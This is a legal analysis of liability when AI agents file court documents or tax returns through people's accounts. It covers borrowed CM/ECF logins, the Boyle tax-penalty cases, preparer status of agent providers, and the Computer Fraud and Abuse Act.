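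Howe admitted that he had not properly checked the draft. The court held that leaving "staff" to supervise the AI's work, instead of doing it himself or giving it to another lawyer, fell short of his duties. It denied him payment for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. Howe's software only drafted, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to software that also files, because a lawyer then has one less occasion to look at the document.

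Inexperience with AI is unlikely to excuse a lawyer. The Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that if lawyers could ever plead ignorance of the risks of filing unverified AI drafts, they no longer can.

### Lawyers who lent their logins

Courts have dealt with borrowed logins mainly in bankruptcy, where small firms file large numbers of standard forms. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas imposed the most severe penalty among these cases in *In re Jones* (2014). The Texas bar had suspended Charles Septowski from practicing law from May through July 2013. During those months, someone used his login to file papers for a couple who had paid his firm $7,500. The papers bore the name of Cameron Chandler, a family lawyer in Alaska who had never met the couple or heard about their case.

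Septowski said his paralegal had told him Chandler would take over, which the paralegal denied. Septowski later admitted that a nonlegal filing firm in Missouri had submitted the papers on his instructions. The court found that he had prepared them himself, but considered this "of no real consequence" to his responsibility. Under the local procedures of the time, any filing made with his login counted as his signature, with no separate requirement that he authorize it. Septowski and the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, had proposed a one-year ban on his filing new cases. The judge barred him from practicing in the district's bankruptcy courts for at least two years.

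*In re Petersen* (2018), decided by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa, involved a lawyer, Larry Melcher, who gave his login to an Omaha law firm so that it could file one client's bankruptcy in Iowa. The firm used it to file three more cases. Melcher said he learned this only after all four cases were on file. The court found that the record did not support him, because the electronic filing system, CM/ECF, had been sending him notices, and one in September 2017 should have alerted him to the second case. He did not tell the firm's paralegal to stop until late October, after the US Trustee had started asking questions, and even then he approved further filings.

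The court concluded that Melcher had knowingly allowed the use of his login and had violated Rule 9011 by failing to inquire adequately. It ordered him to pay $1,000 to a legal aid organization. The Omaha firm had to refund its clients' fees because of false statements about who had received the money. The court refused the US Trustee's request for further penalties because it found no intent to harm the clients.

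In the Vermont case, the US Trustee alleged that Sheldon Katz, a lawyer with no experience representing debtors, had let a company called Synergy Law use his login to file a man's bankruptcy petition. Katz admitted this. He also admitted that he had not reviewed the supporting documents and that he first contacted the man 12 days after the filing. He contested only one allegation, which concerned another debtor.

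The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Vermont agreed with the U.S. Trustee's lawyer that sharing a login is "akin to giving somebody your signature stamp." It found that Katz had violated Rule 9011 without meaning any harm, and that lending the login was his most egregious error. The court limited his penalty to ten hours of free legal work and eight hours of ethics training because he was remorseful, had a clean record and had taken the case to stop an imminent foreclosure.

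The court entered a default judgment against Synergy and its staff, who did not contest the claims. Those claims rested mainly on bankruptcy law's special rules for companies that prepare petitions, so the judgment gives little guidance on whether an agent provider would be liable in other kinds of cases.

In *Meyers v. County of Sacramento*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California threatened to fine two lawyers for sharing a login, but no fine for that stood. In early 2020, Dennise Henderson filed papers for a former client through the login of Stratton Barbee, another of the client's former lawyers. The judge ordered both lawyers to explain why they should not pay $250 each for improper use of a login. Barbee replied on time, and the order mentions no penalty against him. Henderson missed the deadline and was fined $250, but the judge withdrew the fine after she responded.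 In July, the court again ordered her to pay $250, this time for willfully disobeying its orders about how to file.

A lawyer's login also does not count as a client's signature. In the U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *In re Bradley*, a lawyer had a legal assistant file papers showing electronic signatures from clients who had not signed. The court held that the lawyer had violated the bankruptcy rules and deserved sanctions. An agent that adds a client's name to a sworn statement would create the same problem, even if the lawyer approved the filing.

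### The client who filed as the lawyer

The best-known appeal involving a borrowed login dates from 2019. Jordan Hoffman, an Illinois lawyer, had agreed to argue a friend's discrimination appeal but had no time to write the brief. He let her write it and file all 86 pages under his name with his login, according to Rubin and Feher's *Brief full of “gibberish” was actually written by client*. He told the court that he had not read the record, so he did not recognize a "hopeless case," according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer who allowed client to write appeals brief is sanctioned*.

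In *McCurry v. Kenco Logistics Services, LLC* (2020), the Seventh Circuit sanctioned attorney Hoffman under a rule that lets appeals courts penalize frivolous appeals. Law Street Media's *Attorney Sanctioned for “Monstrosity” Brief* reported that the sanctions came to more than $70,000 in the other side's legal fees, plus double costs. Hoffman had authorized everything, so the filing was clearly his. The court penalized him for wasting everyone's time with a hopeless appeal, and the shared password mainly explained how the brief had come about.

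In March 2026, the Third Circuit reprimanded Daniel Pallen, a Pennsylvania lawyer who had put a client's AI-assisted research into briefs without checking it, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Scolds Atty For Using Client's AI Hallucinations* (2026). The case is a closer parallel for AI, though it did not involve a borrowed login. The panel split, and one judge thought a reprimand was too lenient.

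### From a paralegal to an AI agent

Most of this reasoning also applies to a lawyer who lets an agent file unread papers. Katz and Hoffman failed in their duties because they did not check what went to the court under their names. They would have failed in the same way if software had written and submitted the papers.

None of these lawyers had read and approved a sound document and delegated only the upload, a task courts routinely let human staff do. The Northern District of California's *Local Rule 5-1* lets a lawyer authorize another person to file with the lawyer's login, and the lawyer "retains full responsibility" for the document. A lawyer who checks every paper and has an agent submit it has probably met the duty of inquiry. At worst, the lawyer has broken a local rule on who may use the login.

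Human assistants can also explain themselves. Septowski's story lost credibility partly because his paralegal contradicted it in court. An agent cannot testify, but its activity log may be better evidence than anyone's memory, if the lawyer or agent provider has kept it. Judges can ask for some of this information. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* reports that the court in *Whiting v. City of Athens* held that it could ask who wrote a brief, whether AI was used and how the lawyers checked the citations, without violating attorney-client privilege. Asking whether a person or an agent submitted the brief seems no more intrusive.

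The hardest comparison is with staff who file without the lawyer's knowledge. Goldberg Segalla, a law firm, describes a New York lawyer who let paralegal students use his password in his own cases. The students also used it in cases he had nothing to do with, and they admitted in court that he had not given them permission to do so. He still received a public censure for failing to monitor the use of his password and the filings made under his name.

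That outcome suggests that an unauthorized filing can get a lawyer into trouble even if it does not count as the lawyer's signature. Rule 5 governs whether the paper binds the client, but whether the lawyer protected the login is a matter of professional discipline. Giving an agent unrestricted access to CM/ECF is hard to defend as careful supervision. Under Rule 5.3, a lawyer who did not know about an assistant's misconduct is not automatically responsible for it, but can still be at fault for having no reasonable safeguards.

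A lawyer who corrects an agent's single unexpected filing the same day has a much better case than the New York lawyer. Judges generally must find bad faith or willful disobedience to impose sanctions under their inherent powers, and this lawyer has shown neither. A quick correction also matters because courts may set deadlines for disowning a filing. The Iowa court's manual, as quoted in Melcher's case, gave a lawyer 14 days from the electronic notice to dispute a signature, after which the court would presume it authentic.

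Those notices are a weaker safeguard when an agent manages the lawyer's email. The agent might file a paper, receive the notice and archive it before the lawyer sees it. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Iowa expected Melcher to read his notices, and a lawyer who left them to the agent that made the filing would have trouble pleading ignorance. An agent could also make dozens of filings before the lawyer opened the first notice. Sending notices to an inbox the agent cannot access and requiring a human click before each submission would both help.

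Self-represented people have no professional duty to supervise, but Rule 11 applies to them too. The 19th Judicial Circuit Court of Illinois' *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* (2025) makes them fully responsible for their filings whether or not they used AI. They may also face the objection that a filing is void because an agent submitted it, since courts often treat papers that a nonlawyer files for someone else as void. If the person authorized the filing, Rule 5 supports treating it as the person's own, but the objection gets stronger as the agent makes more of the legal decisions.

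### Who may use the password

Courts disagree about who may use a lawyer's login, even when the user is human. *Can an attorney authorize someone else to use their login/password*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of New York, allows sharing only within the same law firm. The Iowa manual limited it to authorized employees of the lawyer's office. An AI agent is neither a colleague nor an employee, so neither rule clearly covers one.

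The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana's *Local Rule 5-7* and the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *RCFC Appendix E* both allow a filer's "authorized agent" to use the filer's login. These rules probably do not settle whether an AI agent qualifies. In law, an agent is ordinarily a person or company that has agreed to act for someone else, and the drafters presumably had paralegals and filing services in mind. CM/ECF also has a filing agent role, which gives a human helper a separate login.

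PACER's *Policy & Procedures* limits each account to its registered user, unless the registration form specifies otherwise, and requires the user to prevent unauthorized use and report it immediately. It does not ban automation in general, but it prohibits collecting data in ways that avoid PACER's fees. It also counts it as misuse to have an automated process repeatedly open the free parts of the system to gather case information. An agent could break that rule by checking a free calendar report every few minutes, but not by opening a docket and paying for it. PACER can still restrict any account that causes congestion.

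The account holder also pays for whatever the agent reads. PACER charges ten cents a page, including for search results, and bills a search that finds nothing as one page. An agent that retrieved 2,000 pages of search results would cost its user $200.

People share PACER accounts, and PACER knows it. In a 2026 notice about new password standards, PACER advises "users sharing their account" to coordinate so that they don't lock each other out. It also tells people who use third-party software to check whether the software needs any changes. The notice would make it awkward for PACER to claim that it expects only the registered person to log in, though it hardly amounts to permission for anyone else to do so.

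### Sealed documents and second factors

Sharing a filer's login can give others access to sealed documents as well as the power to file. *Preventing third-party services' access to restricted information in CM/ECF*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Illinois, warns that giving PACER credentials to an outside service lets it reach those documents "in violation of court order." The warning names no agent product, but it applies to an agent on its provider's servers if the provider holds the lawyer's password. A lawyer could therefore breach a sealing order before the agent has filed anything. Courts have become more concerned about the security of sealed documents. In April 2026, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Middle District of Georgia's *Administrative Order 2026-02* introduced new procedures for them, citing a recent escalation in cyberattacks on CM/ECF.

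By the end of 2025, the federal courts also required everyone with filing access to use multifactor authentication, which adds a second login step, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Reminder*.

Two vendors of court software have responded to multifactor login in opposite ways. CourtDrive says that PACER has cautioned lawyers for years against sharing filing credentials with vendors. It deliberately does not support multifactor login, so that customers connect search-only accounts, which have less access. CourtAlert sells large law firms a vault that stores filing credentials and generates the multifactor codes for staff with the right privileges. As with 1Password, an agent with access to such a vault could pass both login steps.

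### What the new AI orders cover

Courts have written many rules about AI since 2023. Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* lists 688 entries on using AI for filings or drafting. But no rule or order from 2025 or 2026 appears to address an agent that submits a filing itself. The orders mostly address what a document contains and who checked it.

*Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025), from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of California, announced an order effective January 1, 2026, and a form for disclosing and certifying the use of generative AI. An order from the Eastern District of Texas, published by FindLaw, requires a certificate identifying each AI tool used to prepare a document. Read literally, this requirement would not cover an agent that only uploads a brief a human wrote. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence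 and Missouri Rules of Procedural Conduct*, from Missouri's 16th Circuit Court, comes closer to covering that case because it holds lawyers and self-represented people responsible for AI-generated content they present by "signing, filing, submitting, or later advocating it."

The *In re* standing order on generative AI from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida requires a certificate that "the filer or another human" personally reviewed any language AI drafted. The judge evidently assumed that the filer would be human. But an agent that writes the brief can also write the certificate, and if no one reads either, the lawyer must answer for a false certification as well as any errors in the brief.

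## Who answers for a tax return an agent prepares or files?

In the United States, the taxpayer answers to the government for a late or wrong return, no matter who or what prepared it. Courts have applied this rule to people who trusted lawyers, accountants and tax software, and their reasoning would also apply to someone who trusted an AI agent. Criminal charges are harder to bring against a person who never read the return, because the offenses depend on what the taxpayer knew or believed. The agent's provider might also owe penalties as a "tax return preparer," though no court seems to have ruled on this.

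### How a taxpayer signs an electronic return

Americans rarely file tax returns on a website run by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The agency offered a free filing site, Direct File, in 2024 and 2025 but did not reopen it for 2026, so most people use commercial software or a paid preparer. An agent that files a return will therefore usually use an account with a software company, which sends the return to the IRS.

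A taxpayer who pays a preparer to e-file a return signs Form 8879, declaring under penalties of perjury that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, the return is "true, correct, and complete." The form also authorizes the firm that starts the submission, usually the preparer, to add the taxpayer's signature and send the return. A federal appeals court described this procedure in *Lee v. United States*, reproduced in Tax Notes' *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Boyle Rule Applies to E-Filed Returns* (2023).

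People who use consumer software generally sign without that form. They choose a five-digit PIN and prove who they are with a figure from last year's return. An agent with a copy of that return can supply both.

The declaration on Form 1040, the individual income tax return, also states that the taxpayer has examined the return. If an agent enters the PIN before its user has opened the draft, that statement is false even if every figure is right.

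A taxpayer could deny signing the return. Under 26 U.S.C. 6064, a name signed to a return is evidence that the person signed it, so the taxpayer would need contrary evidence, such as the agent's activity log. But winning that argument could leave the taxpayer worse off, because a document generally has to be signed under penalties of perjury to count as a return. A taxpayer who never signed may not have filed at all, and the penalties for lateness keep growing. A court might also decide that someone who kept the refund had accepted the return.

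### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The main offense for false returns, 26 U.S.C. 7206(1), applies to anyone who willfully signs a return under penalties of perjury without believing it is true in every material matter. The general perjury statute, 18 U.S.C. 1621, also depends on what the signer believed. A third statute, 18 U.S.C. 1001, covers people who knowingly and willfully make materially false statements to the federal government. In criminal tax cases, "willfully" means intentionally violating a known legal duty. The Supreme Court held in *Cheek v. United States* (1991) that even an unreasonable misunderstanding of tax law can be a defense if it is sincere.

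Suppose an agent leaves $40,000 of freelance income off a return. A user who noticed the omission and filed anyway may have committed a crime, while one who read the return carefully and missed it has not. A user who never looked at the return had no particular belief about its figures, so to convict them, a prosecutor would probably have to show willful blindness, meaning that the user thought the return was highly likely to be false and deliberately avoided finding out.

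Giving an agent access to a bank account and not checking the return it prepares is careless, but it is not willful blindness. If the agent had warned twice that some income seemed to be missing and the user had told it to file without showing them the return, the user would be in more legal danger, and prosecutors could use the chat history as evidence.

The false statement about having examined the return is a separate problem, because a user who read nothing knows it is untrue. A prosecutor would still have to show that the statement was material, meaning it could have influenced the IRS. Prosecution seems unlikely if the tax figures are right.

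The IRS does not have to prove any of this to impose ordinary civil penalties, which depend on whether the taxpayer took enough care. If a return is late, relying on someone else rarely counts as enough care.

### The duty to file on time

That rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Boyle* (1985). Robert Boyle, the executor of his mother's will, hired a lawyer to prepare the estate's tax return and contacted him several times about its progress. The lawyer told him the return would be filed in plenty of time, but the deadline was missing from the lawyer's calendar and the return was filed three months late. The IRS charged the estate a penalty of $17,124.45.

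The law excuses late filing if the taxpayer had "reasonable cause" and did not willfully neglect to file. In *United States v. Boyle*, the Supreme Court held that relying on an agent, in that case a human lawyer, is not reasonable cause for filing late. The Court accepted that hiring the lawyer was prudent, but said this might settle matters only between Boyle and the lawyer, not Boyle's duty to file on time. Anyone can find out a deadline and check that it was met without knowing tax law.

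The Eleventh Circuit extended the rule to e-filing in *Lee*. Wayne Lee, a Florida surgeon, hired an accountant who prepared his returns for 2014, 2015 and 2016. Lee reviewed each one and signed Form 8879, but the accountant never filed any of them, apparently because his firm's software could not handle returns that complex. Lee said he found out when an IRS agent visited his office in December 2018. By then it was too late to use a $288,409 overpayment from 2014 against his later taxes, and the IRS also charged him more than $70,000 in penalties.

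Lee argued that he had nothing left to do after signing the form. According to Tax Notes' copy of the opinion, the court disagreed because signing the form authorizes a filing but does not transmit the return. Under IRS guidance, an e-filed return does not count as filed until the agency acknowledges accepting it, and Lee never checked for that acknowledgment. He sued the accountant and settled, but the settlement did not reduce what he owed the IRS.

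An agent's user could easily make the same mistake. The agent submits the return and reports that it is done, but the IRS then rejects it because a Social Security number does not match. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Extend Reasonable Cause Defense for the Failure-to-File Penalty* (2022) explains that a rejection notice goes back through the software company. The notice may end up in an inbox that the agent manages. The taxpayer normally has five days to correct and resend a rejected return, so if nobody reads the notice, a return first submitted on time can end up being late.

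A user who blamed the agent for a late filing would probably lose. The *Lee* court cited a 2020 decision holding that relying on tax software was not reasonable cause for filing late. Another court, quoted by The Tax Adviser, thought that even without *Boyle* it would never be reasonable to "blindly take someone's word" about whether a return was filed. Checking for the IRS's acknowledgment takes a few minutes, and the taxpayer should do it personally rather than ask the agent.

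Under *Boyle*, circumstances beyond a taxpayer's control, such as serious illness or postal delays, may excuse a late filing. The Supreme Court also suggested that a person incapable of ordinary care might be excused. This could protect some disabled people who depend on an agent to file, but their incapacity would be the excuse, not the agent's failure. The IRS often waives a first late-filing penalty for people with a clean recent record.

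Judge Barbara Lagoa agreed with the result in *Lee* but was uneasy about it. She wrote that on deadlines "the taxpayer is essentially alone," and was not sure that even an accountant's lie about having filed would excuse the client. The Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, has asked Congress to let taxpayers claim reasonable cause when they rely on a return preparer to e-file. The proposal would help an AI agent's user only if the agent's provider counted as a preparer.

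### When the return is wrong

Taxpayers have a better chance of avoiding a penalty for a wrong return than for a late one. The usual accuracy penalty is 20 percent of the underpaid tax, but taxpayers can avoid it by showing reasonable cause and good faith. The most important factor is generally how hard they tried to work out the correct tax.

Taxpayers have rarely avoided penalties by blaming software for errors on their returns. In the U.S. Tax Court case *Michael G. Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), a man had left the gain on his home sale off his return and wrongly deducted $11,000 for buying a horse, among other errors. He argued that Form 1040 was complicated and that he had used a tax program. The court said such software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it" and upheld the penalty on the errors he admitted. It did not penalize him over a disputed question about retirement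 accounts, because he had a reasonable basis for his position and the court had never decided the point.

Courts gave later taxpayers much the same answer. TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects Geithner Defense* (2010) quotes a case in which a woman compared herself to Timothy Geithner, then Treasury Secretary, who had also made mistakes while using TurboTax. The court upheld the penalties. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Morales v. Comm'r* (2012), a couple blamed TurboTax for a homebuyer credit they should not have claimed, and the judge repeated the line from *Bunney*. According to The Tax Adviser's *Taxpayer cannot blame software*, the court used the line again when upholding penalties against a man named Bulakites for two years' returns.

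The closest parallel to an agent's typing error may be the Busch case. A couple paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest, but their software ignored the decimal point and recorded a deduction of $2,120,125, as Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen But a Two Million Dollar Difference in Mortgage Interest* recounts. An error that large would have been hard to miss. The court agreed with the couple that honest mistakes happen in general, but their failure to review the return undermined their defense, according to Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple’s Penalty Defense*.

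In the U.S. Tax Court case *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011), a taxpayer who had checked his return avoided a penalty for an error in it. Kurt Olsen, a patent attorney, bought a more sophisticated version of his tax software because his wife had received interest from a trust, reported on a form the couple had never seen before. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made an error that kept the interest off the return. He then reviewed the return with the program's checking tools and still missed the error. The judge believed him and canceled the $1,859 penalty.

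*Olsen* is not precedent, because the court decided it under a simplified procedure for small cases. Marr (2013) calls the result wrongful in the subtitle of *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*. In *The TurboTax Defense*, Mock and Shurtz argue that the courts missed a chance to explain when relying on software is justified, and ask the Treasury to write rules.

A user who reads the agent's whole draft and compares it with the source documents but misses one wrong digit has a case much like Olsen's. A user who approves a summary in the chat without opening the return is closer to the Busches.

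But the reasoning in *Bunney* fits AI agents less well than it fits TurboTax. It depends on the taxpayer having typed in the information, whereas an agent may collect the figures itself from email and bank records. If the agent misreads a document, the user didn't supply the bad input. The court also noted that the taxpayer had not shown that anything but his own negligence caused the errors, so someone who can prove that the software was at fault might fare better. An agent's log might provide that proof, but the user would still have to explain why they didn't check the result.

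Calling the agent a tax adviser is a weaker defense. Under *Boyle*, people may reasonably rely on an accountant's or attorney's advice about tax law, because most taxpayers could not spot a mistake in it. For the accuracy penalty, Treasury regulations define advice as the analysis or conclusion of a "person" other than the taxpayer. A company is a person but software is not, so a user might argue that the advice came from the agent's provider. The user would still need to show that it was reasonable to trust an agent with that question.

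### How accurate the models are

Who answers for a return depends partly on how often agents get returns right, and there is little public evidence on that. In July 2025 the tax software company Column Tax published TaxCalcBench, a test in which AI models received all the facts for 51 invented federal returns and had to calculate each one. The best model got fewer than a third of the returns completely right. Models often misused the tax tables and misjudged who qualified for a credit.

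Models have improved greatly since then, so the score is a poor guide to a 2026 agent. TaxCalcBench also tested arithmetic, which many agents can leave to commercial tax software. Those agents' mistakes are more likely to come from missing a document or misunderstanding what a payment was for. The benchmark tested neither, because it gave the models all the facts.

Companies already make promises about accuracy. *Magnetic launches tax agent with accuracy guarantee* (Gaetano, 2026) describes an AI agent that, according to its maker, handles nearly every part of preparing an individual return. A guarantee may reflect the company's confidence, but it is not a measured error rate.

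### What a mistake would cost

Suppose a taxpayer owes $40,000 in tax for the year, but an agent overlooks some income and the return shows only $30,000 in tax. The accuracy penalty is 20 percent of the missing $10,000, or $2,000. The taxpayer also owes the $10,000, plus interest.

For most individuals, the IRS can impose this penalty without proving negligence if the understatement is more than $5,000 and more than 10 percent of the correct tax. The $10,000 error exceeds both thresholds. If the correct tax were $150,000, the error would be less than 10 percent of it, and the penalty would depend on negligence or some other ground.

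Now suppose the return was accurate but the IRS rejected it in April, and the taxpayer owes $10,000. The taxpayer discovers the problem and files and pays on July 15, exactly three months after the deadline. The late-filing penalty is 5 percent of the unpaid tax for each month or part of a month, up to 25 percent (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024), the same rate that applied in *Boyle*. The late-payment penalty is 0.5 percent a month, but the law subtracts it from the late-filing penalty for any month in which both apply.

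The taxpayer therefore owes $1,350 for filing late and $150 for paying late, a total of $1,500 before interest. Waiting one more day, until July 16, would start a fourth month and raise the total to $2,000.

### Could the agent provider be a tax return preparer?

Under 26 U.S.C. 7701(a)(36), a tax return preparer is a person who prepares a return, or a substantial part of one, for compensation, or who employs others to do so. An AI agent cannot be a preparer because it is not a legal person. The company that provides the agent could be one, and the dispute would be over whether the company "prepares" returns and is paid for doing so.

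A company that sells an agent specifically for tax returns clearly receives compensation. This is less certain for a company that sells a general-purpose agent by monthly subscription, because the user pays the same whether or not the agent prepares a tax return. An agent offered for free would be even harder to fit within the definition.

The statute's definition of a tax return preparer excludes people who provide only typing, copying or "other mechanical assistance." An agent that copies wages from a form into a box does little more than that. But if it decides that a trip was a business expense, it has made the sort of judgment people pay accountants for. Treasury regulations treat a person who advises on whether an entry belongs on a return, or how large it should be, as having prepared that entry. A provider could argue that the user made the final decision, and that argument is more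 convincing if the agent explained the choice and waited for an answer.

A provider that counts as a tax return preparer would be subject to penalties under 26 U.S.C. 6694. If a preparer knew or should have known about a position that lacked adequate legal support, and the position caused the return to understate the tax owed, the penalty is the greater of $1,000 or half the preparer's income from the return. For willful or reckless conduct, it is the greater of $5,000 or 75 percent of that income. At $1,000 each, 10,000 bad returns would cost a provider $10 million, even if it earned only a few dollars from each. The IRS would first have to show what the provider should have known about each position, and a preparer who acted in good faith with reasonable cause can avoid the smaller penalty.

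Preparers must also identify themselves on returns. The signing preparer is the individual with primary responsibility for the return's accuracy, and needs a preparer tax identification number from the IRS. The agent's provider would have to assign employees to that role, and they could hardly review millions of returns. It would be easier to design the agent so that users make the decisions. A company that submits returns directly to the IRS also needs the agency's approval as an e-file provider, whether or not it prepares them.

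A provider may have confidentiality duties in any case. Under 26 U.S.C. 7216, it is a crime for preparers to knowingly or recklessly disclose tax return information without permission. The regulations under that law define "preparer" more broadly, including businesses that develop software used to prepare or file returns. That definition plainly covers the maker of a tax agent and might cover the maker of a general-purpose agent that people use to file.

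### Professionals who use agents

Lawyers, certified public accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the IRS must follow Treasury rules called Circular 230. The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility, which enforces those rules, issued an alert about AI on June 24, 2026. The alert's main point was that AI should support professional judgment and that "final decisions must always rest with qualified professionals," according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*.

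Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*, a summary written with the help of an AI tool, quotes the alert at length. Under the duty of due diligence, practitioners must review everything AI produces, including facts, citations and calculations, before they give it to a client or submit it to the IRS. An accountant who lets an agent prepare and file returns before anyone reviews them would violate that duty even if the returns were correct.

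The people in charge of a firm must also set up adequate procedures, which the alert says should cover staff training, data security and the vetting of outside AI tools. A partner who willfully or recklessly fails to take reasonable steps can face discipline. Practitioners must also understand how the tools work and where they fail. They may break the fee rules if they bill clients for hours that the AI saved.

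The alert also tells practitioners to use only secure AI that their firm has approved and warns against uploading taxpayer information to public systems. Trying out a personal agent on a client's file could therefore break confidentiality rules.

A client signs Form 8879 after reviewing a particular return. If the agent later adds another deduction, IRS rules for e-file providers require a new signature before filing unless the changes are very small.

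Not everyone who prepares returns for money has to follow Circular 230. A federal appeals court ruled in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) that the IRS could not use its power over representatives to regulate people who only prepare returns. *Drawing the Line* (2026), an alert from the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility, covers that distinction. An unlicensed preparer who uses an agent still faces the preparer penalties but may not have the duties described in the AI alert. An IRS advisory committee called for regulation of preparers in June 2026 (Cohn, 2026, *IRS advisory committee recommends AI, preparer safeguards*).

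### What the tax offices say about logins

The June alert covers professionals, and the IRS does not seem to have published any rules for taxpayers who use their own agents. Individuals can use an IRS online account to view balances and past records and make payments, but not to file a Form 1040. For most filings, whether an agent may use the taxpayer's tax software account depends on the software company's terms. The IRS has said more about its own plans. In November 2026, an official said the agency was piloting an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases, according to Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026).

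Australia is stricter about automation. Individuals reach the tax office through myGov, which bans the use of bots without written permission. Registered tax professionals have a separate service, and the Australian Taxation Office's *Terms of use in Online services for agents* (November 2024 version) restricts it to "human interaction only." Professionals may not share their passwords or use bots to extract data. The office monitors use for abnormal patterns and can suspend or end access.

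Like myGov's ban, these terms seem aimed mainly at data harvesting, but an AI agent that slowly fills in one form still isn't human. The terms also make the professional responsible for any loss a breach causes anyone, though that responsibility is reduced if the tax office was partly at fault. A tax professional whose AI agent lodged the wrong figures could therefore have to cover the loss and stop using the service. The tax office directs software to Standard Business Reporting, a separate channel it built for programs and larger volumes.

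HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, has told taxpayers never to share their login details, even with a tax adviser. It does not seem to have said whether this applies to AI agents, but a taxpayer who types their password into the agent provider's remote browser goes against the advice. Advisers instead use their own accounts, with the client's authorization, so HMRC can see which adviser made a change.

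## Is it a computer crime?

An account holder who lets an AI agent use their account is probably not committing a federal computer crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes people who enter computers or files they have no right to enter, and courts have been reluctant to treat breaking a website's rules as that kind of intrusion. The agent's provider runs a greater risk, especially if it connects to a portal from its own servers after the agency has told it to stop. No court seems to have applied the CFAA to an AI agent on a government portal. The closest decision concerns shopping on Amazon, and the judges deliberately kept it narrow.

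### What the statute covers

18 U.S.C. 1030(a)(2) is the offense most likely to matter. It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization," or who "exceeds authorized access," and thereby obtains information. Reading information on a screen counts as obtaining it. Subparagraph (B) covers information from any federal department or agency, and the CFAA's definition of "department" includes the judicial branch, so information from the courts' filing system is covered. A state unemployment system is not federal, but subparagraph (C) covers information from any "protected computer," which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet.

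Congress did not define "access" or "without authorization," but it defined exceeding authorized access as entering a computer with permission and using that access to obtain or alter information one is not entitled to obtain or alter. A resident who logs in to a stranger's benefits account has no authorization. A resident who logs in to their own account and reaches the stranger's file by changing a number in the web address has probably exceeded authorized access.

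Section 1030(a)(3) protects the federal government's nonpublic computers. Entering one without authorization is a crime even if the intruder obtains nothing. If the government shares the computer with other users, the intrusion must also affect the government's use of it. Unlike a portal's home page, the pages behind its login are plausibly nonpublic. The offense does not cover people who only exceed their authorized access, so it is a poor fit for someone with a valid account.

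Section 1030(a)(6) makes it a crime to traffic in passwords with intent to defraud. If the password is for a computer used by or for the federal government, prosecutors don't have to show an effect on commerce. "Traffic" includes transferring a password to someone else, so a taxpayer who types a password into an agent provider's remote browser may have transferred it. But a taxpayer filing their own honest return has no intent to defraud, unlike someone who sells verified Login.gov accounts to people who steal government benefits.

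A first offense under any of these provisions is usually a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in prison. An (a)(2) offense can become a felony with up to five years if, for example, the person acted for financial gain. Victims can also sue, normally if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. Because the CFAA's definition of "person" includes government entities, an agency could sue an agent provider without waiting for prosecutors.

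### Borrowed passwords and withdrawn permission

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, has decided most of the leading cases about shared logins. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), usually called *Nosal II*, David Nosal had left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry to start a competing business. The firm ended his computer access and that of two colleagues who left to work with him, but they kept using its database with the password of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there.

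The court held that the former employees had acted without authorization because the assistant could not give them permission that the firm had withdrawn. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented, warning that this reasoning could make criminals of ordinary people who share passwords. The majority considered former employees raiding a database very different from ordinary password sharing, but did not draw a clear line between the two.

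A week later the same court decided *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks onto one page. Facebook users gave Power their logins, and Power used their accounts to promote itself to their friends. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its network address. Power then switched to other addresses.

The court reasoned that Power could have believed the users' permission was enough until the letter arrived, but not afterward. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes the rule as letting a platform revoke a third party's access even when users voluntarily shared their credentials. The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Both holdings matter for portals because an agency can publish a ban on automation without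 writing to a particular agent provider.

### A police database and public web pages

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a law enforcement database. He had valid credentials, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to obtain license plate records, whatever his motive.

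The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a computer. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies count too. The opinion therefore doesn't settle whether a portal's written ban on automated access is a gate. Such a ban concerns how someone enters, whereas the rule Van Buren broke concerned what he wanted the information for.

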